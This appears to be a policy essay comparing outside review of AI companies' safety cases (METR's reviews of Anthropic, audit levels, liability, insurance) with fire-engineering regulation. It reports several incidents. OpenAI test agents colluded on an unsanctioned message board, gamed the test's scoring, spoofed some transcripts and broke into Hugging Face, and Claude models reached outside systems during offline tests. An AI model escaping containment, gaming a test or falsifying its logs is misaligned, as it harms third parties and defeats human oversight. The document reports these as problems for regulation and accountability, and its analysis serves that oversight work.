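METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have given the same answer, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. METR also thought the wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

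Five of the 16 participants had first given higher answers. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic while preparing the May review. METR's March review, written with less information, had repeated Anthropic's mistaken claim that all five changed their answers.

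An official with no knowledge of machine learning could have objected to the survey's answer options, but they would have had to see them first, and Anthropic had shared the questions privately.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original report. It similarly wrote in March that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks.

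That is a problem for anyone who wants AI regulators to decide before a model's release, as building authorities decide before people move in. A regulator reviewing Opus 4.6 before its release would have had no record of public use to consult. By METR's account, the regulator would probably have been right to respond to the report on automated research by asking Anthropic for much more information.

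### More access and more redactions

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a relatively light review based on a single internal document. METR had agreed to it before Anthropic changed its terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six evaluators and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

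Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written on this subject in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

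Readers had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The report opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders cannot weigh for themselves.

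Anthropic also expressed less certainty in its private report than in its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close the estimate was to two.

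### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

METR has also reviewed an AI failure after it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They published it on 26 August, in the same week as OpenAI's own technical report.

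The agents were supposed to work separately, but Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 of them shared an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. About 700 took part in the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account by the Italian technology company noze. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

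Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000. To read them all in six days, working eight hours a day, the three investigators would each have needed to get through about eight a minute, so they presumably relied on samples and software. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been spoofed, so a reviewer can't treat an AI system's logs as a reliable account of what it did.

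A month before the report came out, METR had described the access a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, this included running the models involved to see whether they misbehaved again, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest questions, METR wanted to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Six days would hardly be enough for that. OpenAI also decided which dates counted as the incident, but it made no redactions important to the conclusions except those the report points out.

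Preparing for an outside review can uncover mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR's review noticed a batch the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

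### Who appoints the reviewer and who has to listen

METR's reviews do well on several of the conditions that matter in building. New Zealand's engineers are supposed to log every question and answer, and METR's appendices come fairly close, listing dates, requests and the company's responses. In its March and May reviews, METR wrote one version about Anthropic's original report and another about the revised report, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic acted on. At 230 High Street in Christchurch, the reviewers signed while problems remained, and the council heard about them only later. METR also accepted conclusions before every problem was resolved, but it published the remaining problems.

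The arrangement is weaker in how the reviewer is appointed. Anthropic chose METR, decided what to show it and, until October 2026, could stop a review from being published. METR called the veto a feature of a pilot and wanted companies to be able to redact reviews but not block them. It had already secured this limit for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of four developers, none of which could block publication. Even so, METR warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

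No procedure settles a serious disagreement either. METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical objection means METR would probably reject the main conclusion. None of its first three reviews contains one. METR could publish a critical objection in a later review, but it has no power to delay a release. In Massachusetts, by contrast, an engineered design normally gets no permit until a state board agrees.

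### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system, in which qualified outsiders with access to private information would verify what developers claim about safety and security. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how well it protects its data and how it makes safety decisions. Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR and other organisations that could expect to carry out such audits.

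They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves.

| Level | What the auditor does | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Now, as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
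| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this could include the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company used its computers, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

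Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as best practice as of January 2026. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. Neither level would protect a regulator against a company that set out to deceive its auditor, the way the architect Hidetsugu Aneha deceived Japan's building inspectors with doctored printouts.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that they disclose financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't settle on one.

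### Assessment on the developers' terms

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes outside assessment as something developers commission "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

The Forum lists three jobs for assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, examining its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow. They can test the model with their own methods. Or they can supply skills or staff that the developer lacks. METR's reviews of the risk reports mostly fall under the first job. The third is closer to consultancy than review, and a regulator that read only that "outside experts took part" could easily confuse the two.

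The Forum acknowledges that someone who reviews only documents sees how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. It also notes that repeating a test can expose errors in the original but takes time and computing power, and that the company may be unable to share everything the assessor needs.

Developers have some good reasons to want control over timing. A biologist who tests a half-trained model may learn little, and a company can't host every organisation that wants access. But a building owner could give similar reasons for delaying a review. The Forum's account leaves the decision with the developer whose claims are under review. It describes no way for a regulator to order an assessment that the developer would prefer to avoid, though regulatory compliance was outside the scope of its report.

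### Auditors appointed under the Accord

The signatories of the White House Accord have until the end of December to hire an outside auditor. Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September, before it signed. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, also lists METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has its own pilot with four outside organisations.

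Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is hard to judge by this standard. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies and train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so it would easily survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but the managers who run its Claude business would not want their colleagues to write a damning report on Anthropic.

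### Too few reviewers

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work to a high standard. Even METR lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so its May review did not look deeply into whether AI research was a good early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR staff are also involved in many of the projects described here, so any blind spot METR has will affect several developers' reviews.

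Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors, which would let METR, for example, bring in a biologist. Anthropic did something similar by choosing SecureBio. Some of DeepMind's reviewers had never worked on a safety case and still contributed to a strong critique, which is also encouraging.

Funding for evaluation is also arriving quickly. In August 2026 METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two companies' investment would average about $400 million a year, more than four times the funding that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025. This funding should help train many new reviewers, but regulators will have to pay more to hire them.

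### Reviewers who come from the industry

Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October 2026 review, and Miles Brundage both used to work at OpenAI. A long cooling-off period would temporarily bar people like them from reviewing developers' safety claims, although they are among the few who can do it. A regulator could instead let former employees review only rival companies' models, though in a small industry they may have friends at those companies too.

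METR depends on developers more for access than for fees. It did the Hugging Face investigation unpaid, although OpenAI covered the model access it used. But it can't review private evidence without a company's permission, and a company that dislikes a review can invite another reviewer next time. This doesn't seem to have silenced METR, which has published criticism, including that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. But it has accepted the overall conclusion in each of the reviews whose verdicts appear above. Anthropic may have been right each time, so METR's independence won't be properly tested until it concludes that a model is too dangerous to use.

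### Secrecy

Companies reasonably fear leaks, because a reviewer's notes could help a rival or an attacker trying to get around a model's safeguards. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

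This is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but some people outside the company could still see it. METR thought Anthropic's redactions in October 2025 struck a reasonable balance, and the few in March 2026 had little effect on its conclusions. In November the redactions removed most of the evidence that mattered. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public get a summary while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. A regulator could then check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's secrets, if it had someone who could follow that reasoning and systems secure enough to store the full report.

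### Reviews that arrive late

The October 2025 review appeared ten weeks after METR received the draft and five months after Opus 4 went on sale. The May 2026 review took nine weeks and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had by then. METR's November review covered models from almost four months earlier.

Reviewers can save time by starting before the developer's report is finished. Evaluators who work inside a company, for example, can follow a model through training. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or incident. Reviewers would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

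The developer could also wait. METR's March review took four weeks from first draft to publication, and some building developers in Scotland have waited far longer for a decision on a fire design. A month's delay puts an AI company at a large disadvantage when its rivals don't have to wait, so few would volunteer. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of that disadvantage.

### Nothing settled to audit against

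AI reviewers have no equivalent of the established accounting rules that a financial auditor uses to check a company's accounts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, without technical standards for testing frontier models, assessors design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. Anthropic says there are also no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. In March, METR complained that Anthropic had never given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without such a figure, two competent reviewers could read the same results and disagree about whether the company had made its case.

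Brundage and colleagues would have auditors start with existing standards, checking each company against its own safety policy, the law and the industry's best practice. They also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Checking a company against its own policy is a weak test if the policy is vague, but METR's doubt about the early warning threshold shows that it can still produce a finding that is awkward for the company.

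Some of METR's most useful findings didn't depend on a technical standard. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and had wrongly believed that its training put negligible pressure on a model's reasoning. Reviewers can look for mistakes like these now. But they can't decide for the public whether a risk of catastrophe is low enough to allow a model's release, so a regulator still has to make that judgment when METR agrees that the risk is "very low".

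## Professional liability and insurance

If a fire shows that a building's design was dangerous, the owners can sue the engineer responsible. In principle, this threat protects people even when no official can follow the engineer's calculations. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that people who have to pay for the harm they cause will weigh each precaution against the harm it prevents, and that they often know far more about both than a regulator does. He thought regulation worked better where those who cause harm can't afford to pay for it or are unlikely to be sued.

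Insurance can add a second check. Many engineering firms buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims over poor work, so insurers have a reason to look into an engineer's training and past claims, and to charge careless engineers more or refuse to cover them. A building authority could learn something about an engineer by asking whether anyone will insure them.

Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers learn much less about fire engineers, whose mistakes may stay hidden for decades.

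### From a mistake to a payment

Liability makes engineers more careful only if they expect everything in the left-hand column to happen.

| What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The engineer owes a legal duty to whoever suffers the loss | The owner bought the building later and has no contract with the engineer |
| Somebody finds the flaw and traces it to the engineer | No serious fire happens, or nobody examines the design afterwards |
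| The owner sues in time | The legal time limit runs out first |
| The court can tell bad work from bad luck | Experts disagree about what a competent engineer would have done |
| The engineer or an insurer can pay | The firm has closed, or its policy excludes fire safety |
| The insurer charges careless engineers more | The insurer can't tell who is careless, so everyone pays the same |

A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the time limit and the engineer's ability to pay matter. Suppose a design has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, which an extra check costing £5,000 would find. Each year, there is a one in 5,000 chance of a fire that would expose the flaw and cause £50 million of damage. The expected loss over 30 years is £15,000 (5% × 30/5,000 × £50 million), so an engineer who had to pay for all of it would, on average, save money by doing the check.

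If owners can sue for only six years, the engineer's expected loss falls to £3,000 and the check no longer pays for itself. Even if they can sue for 30 years, the expected loss is only £1,500 if the firm and its insurer can pay just £5 million between them, so the check still doesn't pay for itself. Many engineers would do it anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but liability would add little incentive.

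### The ordinarily competent practitioner

In May 1984, methane exploded in an underground valve house at Abbeystead in Lancashire while a group of villagers was visiting. The explosion killed 16 people. The Court of Appeal later held the designers, consulting engineers Binnie and Partners, liable for negligence.

English courts still cite Lord Justice Bingham's description in that case of a professional's duty. As Spinardi quotes him, professionals should know what the ordinary member of their profession knows, keep up with new discoveries and recognise the limits of their own skill. They must bring "no less expertise, skill and care than other ordinarily competent members" would, but need not bring more.

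Bingham thought the designers had met this standard, but the other two judges outvoted him. Even in civil engineering, an old profession with plenty of shared knowledge, judges could disagree about whether an ordinary engineer would have expected the gas.

The standard of care is harder for courts to apply in fire engineering. Spinardi argues that it works only if there is a level of knowledge that all accredited fire engineers should have. If an owner claimed that an engineer should have assumed a fast fire instead of a medium one, each side could probably find a respectable expert to support it. Academics told Meacham, in his study for the Scottish Government, that the standard of care in Scottish fire engineering was not clearly defined. They also said people believed that local authorities were liable for the designs they approved. If fire engineers could certify their own designs, that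 liability would move to the engineers.

### The Lacrosse fire

In November 2014 a man staying on the eighth floor of the Lacrosse tower in Melbourne left a cigarette end in a plastic food container on the balcony. The first fire crew arrived at 2.29 am, six minutes after the alarm, and found the fire already at level 14. Six minutes later it had reached the roof, above level 21. About 400 people got out unhurt.

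The fire had climbed the outside of the building through aluminium panels with a core of pure polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The owners claimed more than A$12 million to cover the damage and replace the remaining panels. *Owners Corporation No.1 of PS613436T v L.U. Simon Builders Pty Ltd* (2019), a decision of the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT), explains who had to pay.

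The builder was liable to the owners because the law made it guarantee that its materials were suitable and complied with the building code. But the tribunal found that the builder had taken reasonable care, so it could recover most of the money from the professionals who had not. The Court of Appeal changed their shares slightly in 2021 (Kennedys, *The Victorian Court of Appeal reapportions the contractors' responsibility for combustible cladding*). The tribunal awarded A$5.75 million at first and left most of the rest of the claim for later. The last column applies the final shares to that first award.

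| | Main failure | 2019 | 2021 | Share of A$5.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engineer | Did not do the full assessment it had promised or warn anyone about the panels | 39% | 42% | A$2.41 million |
| Building surveyor | Approved panels that broke the building code | 33% | 30% | A$1.72 million |
| Architect | Specified the panels and did not check that the builder's sample complied | 25% | 25% | A$1.44 million |
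| Smoker | Did not put out the cigarette | 3% | 3% | A$0.17 million |

The smoker took no part in the case and nobody sought an order against him, so the builder had to absorb his share.

The fire engineer knew that the design included aluminium composite panels and that polyethylene was highly combustible. The firm's director said his job was to assess only the departures from the rules that the building surveyor pointed out, not to go on "never ending searches" for others. But the firm had promised in its contract to do a "full fire engineering assessment". Judge Woodward thought an email or a comment at a design meeting would have been enough of a warning. Of the five fire engineers who gave expert evidence, all except the one the firm called thought a proper assessment would have identified the risk.

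The building surveyor was a private firm that did the job of a building authority by issuing the building permit. The code required external walls to be non-combustible but made an exception for certain bonded laminates. The surveyor thought the exception covered these panels, and three senior surveyors testified that much of the industry thought so too. Under Victorian law, professionals have a defence if they followed a practice that many respected colleagues accepted as competent, unless the practice was unreasonable.

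Woodward accepted that the practice was widespread but found it irrational. The exception strictly limited the thickness of the glue in a panel. As the surveyors read it, the exception put no limit on a plastic core that was just as combustible and made up at least half of the panel. He found little evidence that any of the surveyors had analysed the wording for themselves, and he blamed confirmation bias. All the fire engineers in the case said the panels did not comply, so the surveyor could have learned this by asking one.

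The appeal judges agreed that this defence failed. They reduced the surveyor's share because the tribunal had also blamed the surveyor for not querying the fire engineer's incomplete description of the cladding. The query would have changed nothing, because the fire engineer already knew about the panels.

The threat of a lawsuit had not made these professionals careful enough. The surveyor's lawyers argued that Australian builders had used such panels on tall buildings for 40 years without incident, which may explain why nobody felt much need to reread the code. The tribunal reached a well-informed judgement, but it needed 22 days of hearings and advice from five fire engineers, and its decision came more than four years after the fire. Deciding liability therefore requires much the same experts that a building authority lacks, and they are hired once the damage is large enough to justify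 the expense.

### When the building authority pays

In New Zealand, homeowners can sue the council that approved a defective house. Tens of thousands of homes there, mostly built in the 1990s and early 2000s, let in water and rotted. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

Many of the builders and developers had closed by the time owners sued, but the councils still existed. Under New Zealand's rule of joint and several liability, each party responsible for a loss may have to pay all of it. For example, if a court holds a bankrupt builder 80% responsible for a NZ$1 million repair and the council 20%, the council pays the full million. Under proportionate liability, the council would pay NZ$200,000 and the owner would lose the rest.

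This gave councils a strong reason to be careful, but it didn't give them the engineers they needed to check designs. A council that can't check a design can protect itself by collecting signatures from people who have insurance. The council at 230 High Street in Christchurch relied on signed statements from two peer reviewers, and the design was still defective.

Insurers mostly responded to the leaky homes by withdrawing cover. New Zealand's private certifiers went out of business in the early 2000s after insurers stopped covering them for such claims. RiskPool, a fund through which councils insured one another, excluded leaks from its cover in 2009.

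In August 2025 the government announced that it would switch to proportionate liability, and it planned to put a bill to Parliament in early 2026. Ministers argued that joint and several liability made councils too cautious and left ratepayers paying what others owed. The change would move the risk of a builder going bankrupt from councils to homeowners, who know even less about construction, so the government also planned compulsory warranties for new homes and compulsory insurance for design professionals.

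English councils face much less liability. In 1990 the House of Lords decided in Murphy v Brentwood that a council which negligently approves a house does not owe the owner the cost of repairing it.

### Longer claims and less insurance in England

Under the Defective Premises Act 1972, anyone who takes on work to provide a home in England must do it properly, so that the home is fit to live in. Owners used to have six years after completion to sue. The Building Safety Act 2022 extended this to 15 years for homes finished since 28 June 2022, and to 30 years for those finished earlier.

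In the calculation above, a 15-year limit would raise the engineer's expected loss from £3,000 to £7,500, enough to make the £5,000 check worthwhile. The 30-year limit covers only finished work, so it can't make anyone more careful, but it helps owners who discovered dangerous cladding too late to sue under the old limit. The duty doesn't extend to the private inspectors who approved those homes, because the Court of Appeal decided in 2019 that they check the work and do not take part in providing the home.

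Longer time limits for claims also make insurance harder to provide. A professional indemnity policy normally covers claims made while it is in force, whenever the engineer did the work. An insurer that takes on a firm today may therefore have to pay for a 1990s design by somebody who has since retired. The insurer can't make that design safer, so it raises the price or excludes the risk.

After the Grenfell Tower fire, insurers raised premiums and restricted cover. In a 2021 survey by the Construction Leadership Council, an industry body, firms reported that premiums had nearly quadrupled at their latest renewal, and about a quarter had lost work because of limits on their cover. Many policies excluded cladding or fire safety altogether. Some private building inspectors could not get full cover, so in 2019 the government relaxed its insurance rules to let them keep working. In 2022 the government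 also had to back an insurance scheme for the professionals who assess whether external walls are safe, because too few could buy cover.

Australia had similar problems with insurance. The law firm Holding Redlich (2021) says the Lacrosse case helped trigger exclusions, withdrawn cover and higher premiums for architects, surveyors and fire engineers. Grenfell and other cladding claims probably contributed too.

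If an insurer excludes fire safety from one engineer's policy, a building authority might take that as a reason to look closely at the engineer's work. But when insurers exclude fire safety for nearly everyone, careful engineers lose their cover along with careless ones, so the authority cannot use an exclusion to tell them apart.

### Who could sue over an AI safety case

A building owner can often sue a fire engineer's firm separately from the developer. The people who write an AI company's safety case are usually its employees, so the company would normally pay any damages for their mistakes. Its customers' contracts usually limit what they can claim. Anyone else harmed by the model would have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty of care, which is easier for someone who was injured than for a business that only lost money.

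An outside evaluator who reports to an AI developer's board might owe no legal duty to the public. In 1990 the House of Lords decided in Caparo v Dickman that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had relied on the audit when they bought shares, and the evaluator could make a similar argument.

If there is a duty, the court has to decide what an ordinarily competent developer would have done. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so ordinary practice may be whatever those companies do. A judge can find a whole industry's practice unreasonable, as Woodward did in Lacrosse, but he had a written code and five independent fire engineers to help him. A court hearing an AI case would have no equivalent code, and many of the available experts would have worked for the defendant or its rivals.

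A developer's promises might give the court a firmer basis for judgment, as the fire engineer's contract did at Lacrosse. California and the EU already require developers to write safety frameworks. But if courts hold developers to their promises, lawyers will advise developers to promise less.

Victims also have to trace the harm. A company whose data leaks may never learn that an AI agent took it, or which developer's model the agent used. If a criminal used the model, the developer will blame the criminal. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and ease some of these difficulties. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The rules protect only individuals,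 so a company like Hugging Face could not use them.

### California v. OpenAI

California avoided some of these obstacles when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state is not seeking damages for negligence, so it doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care.

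The state still argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the state might not have known whom to sue.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has taken extensive steps to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson also said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The Lacrosse surveyor also pointed to what the rest of its industry did, and lost. But the spokesperson was answering a reporter, and OpenAI may rely on different arguments in court.

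The suit has already made some information public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company in September.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. But the court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more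 than the money, but the judge would need expert help to decide what the order should require.

Other cases may require courts to say what competent AI development looks like. Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The court could decide the strict liability claim without settling what a competent developer does, because a company can be strictly liable even if it was careful.

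### What insurers won't cover

Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. It excludes claims that arise from almost any use of AI.

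Insurers have good reason to be wary. They can cover thousands of buildings because few will burn in the same year, but one flaw in a popular AI model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers also have little experience to base prices on.

Some specialists do sell AI cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This is close to what Hartford did with boilers. It could work for common failures, such as an agent leaking customer data, because the insurer would see enough of them to learn from.

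A catastrophe could cause far more harm than a developer's insurance would cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would cause $13 billion of harm, and $300 million would cover about 2% of it. OpenAI might be able to pay the rest, but the harm from a much worse disaster could exceed the value of everything the company owns, and the company would pay nothing for the excess.

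The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem by pooling risk. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. AI developers could do the same, which would give each of them a financial reason to watch the others.

### Whether liability can do without an expert regulator

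Supporters of liability can accept much of this and still prefer liability to a regulator that approves safety cases it doesn't understand. A developer that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent that harm, including knowledge that no official would think to ask for. It also has a reason to keep looking for dangers after a regulator would have approved the model.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, the court should add punitive damages to reflect that risk. For example, if the developer had run a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and a court could charge the developer that much after an accident that did far less damage. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk before any catastrophe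 happened.

But somebody has to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case didn't think they could put reliable numbers even on much weaker claims. A jury would have to choose between opposing experts' estimates, and a tenfold error would change the damages by billions of dollars.

The threat of a lawsuit can change what a company does before any harm occurs, so the usual objection that liability acts only after the harm is a little unfair. Critics also object that liability leaves the regulator no better informed, and this is often right. A regulator that leaves safety to the courts still can't tell whether the next model is dangerous, and companies often settle claims privately, so officials may never see the evidence.

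A regulator could learn more if the law required developers to report claims, settlements and any AI exclusions in their insurance. If an official saw that an insurer would cover a model for office work but not for running a chemical plant, they would know what to ask about, though they would still need an expert to find out why.

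## State review bodies and standard calculation methods

Most councils can't justify hiring a fire engineer, but a national government can hire several and let every council consult them. It can also reduce how much officials have to judge by publishing the calculation that designers must use and the result they must reach. New Zealand has tried both approaches.

### New Zealand's Design Review Unit

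*Technical Audit of New Zealand Fire Service Design Review Unit* (Kurban and Chow, 2006) explains that the fire service's Design Review Unit had ten working days to send a council its advice about escape and firefighting. The council had to consider the advice but made its own decision, and if the unit missed the deadline the council could go ahead without it.

A state review body soon sees far more designs than any one council. Wade (2009), in *Technical Audit of New Zealand Fire Service Design Review Unit*, worked from a list of 1,209 projects. Seven of the unit's engineers had reviewed about 92% of them. One design firm had 206 projects on the list, so the unit had many chances to learn that firm's habits.

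Wade picked 25 projects, 24 of which had a fire report to assess. The designer's investigation was not thorough enough in ten of those 24, and the analysis was not rigorous enough in nine. Meacham later quoted this as "approximately 40%". One engineer justified a combustible ceiling by calculating that the smoke under it would stay cool enough on average, but ignored the hotter gas that flows along the ceiling. Another used a foreign code because it was more lenient.

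With so few reports, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 22% and 63%. Wade also relied on spot checks and left out firms that had submitted only a few designs. But engineers were making these mistakes on fairly easy work. Two-thirds of the designs followed the official standard solution with at most minor departures, and none was performance-based throughout.

Wade rated the technical accuracy of 71% of the unit's replies as good or very good. The engineering consultancy Aurecon audited a different sample of 25 replies in the same month and gave only 15% that rating, though it found 80% at least acceptable (Aurecon's *Technical Audit Of New Zealand Fire Service Design Review Unit* (2009)). The different samples may explain some of the gap, but the rest suggests that experts disagree about what a good review looks like, as the nine Swedish fire services disagreed about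 the Helsingborg warehouse.

The unit struggled with some of the best reports. According to Aurecon, its comments on two of the more detailed ones were more thorough but its overall assessment was poorer, because it kept returning to the standard solution instead of judging the whole design. It also resisted the argument that a place like a swimming pool contains little that can burn. Wade describes a plan for serviced apartments that had sprinklers and smoke detectors but ordinary doors instead of self-closing fire doors. The unit correctly pointed out that the designer had not shown this was safe enough, but it then concluded, also without analysis, that the design would make the building significantly less safe.

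These reviewers were qualified fire engineers but still reasoned from the code, so hiring experts doesn't always prevent this. Ten days left them little time for anything else. Wade also blamed the unit's distance from designers and owners, which gave it no reason to care how its caution affected them. The unit often never learned what the council did with its advice. Scotland's fire service made the same complaint to Meacham in 2018.

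All three audits recommended involving the unit earlier, when the designer writes the brief. The change in the law that ended the unit's routine detailed reviews had roughly that effect. Meacham reports in a study for the Scottish Government that councils now typically consult the fire service at the brief stage, if there is a brief. The fire service would therefore miss a mistake in the finished analysis like the one about the ceiling.

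### The Scottish hub

In a 2018 proposal to the Scottish Government, Meacham recommended setting up a small central hub for complex fire designs. A full-time "gatekeeper" would decide which designs needed central review, and a panel of four would review them with help from outside specialists.

Most of the people Meacham consulted liked the idea but disagreed about whether the hub should advise or decide. Some asked what difference advice would make if the local verifier could ignore it. The fire service argued that its own engineers already did much of this work, and that experts still working in the market would not be independent. Local verifiers told him that every fire-engineered design had needed changes before approval, but that Scotland didn't get many such designs (Scottish Government).

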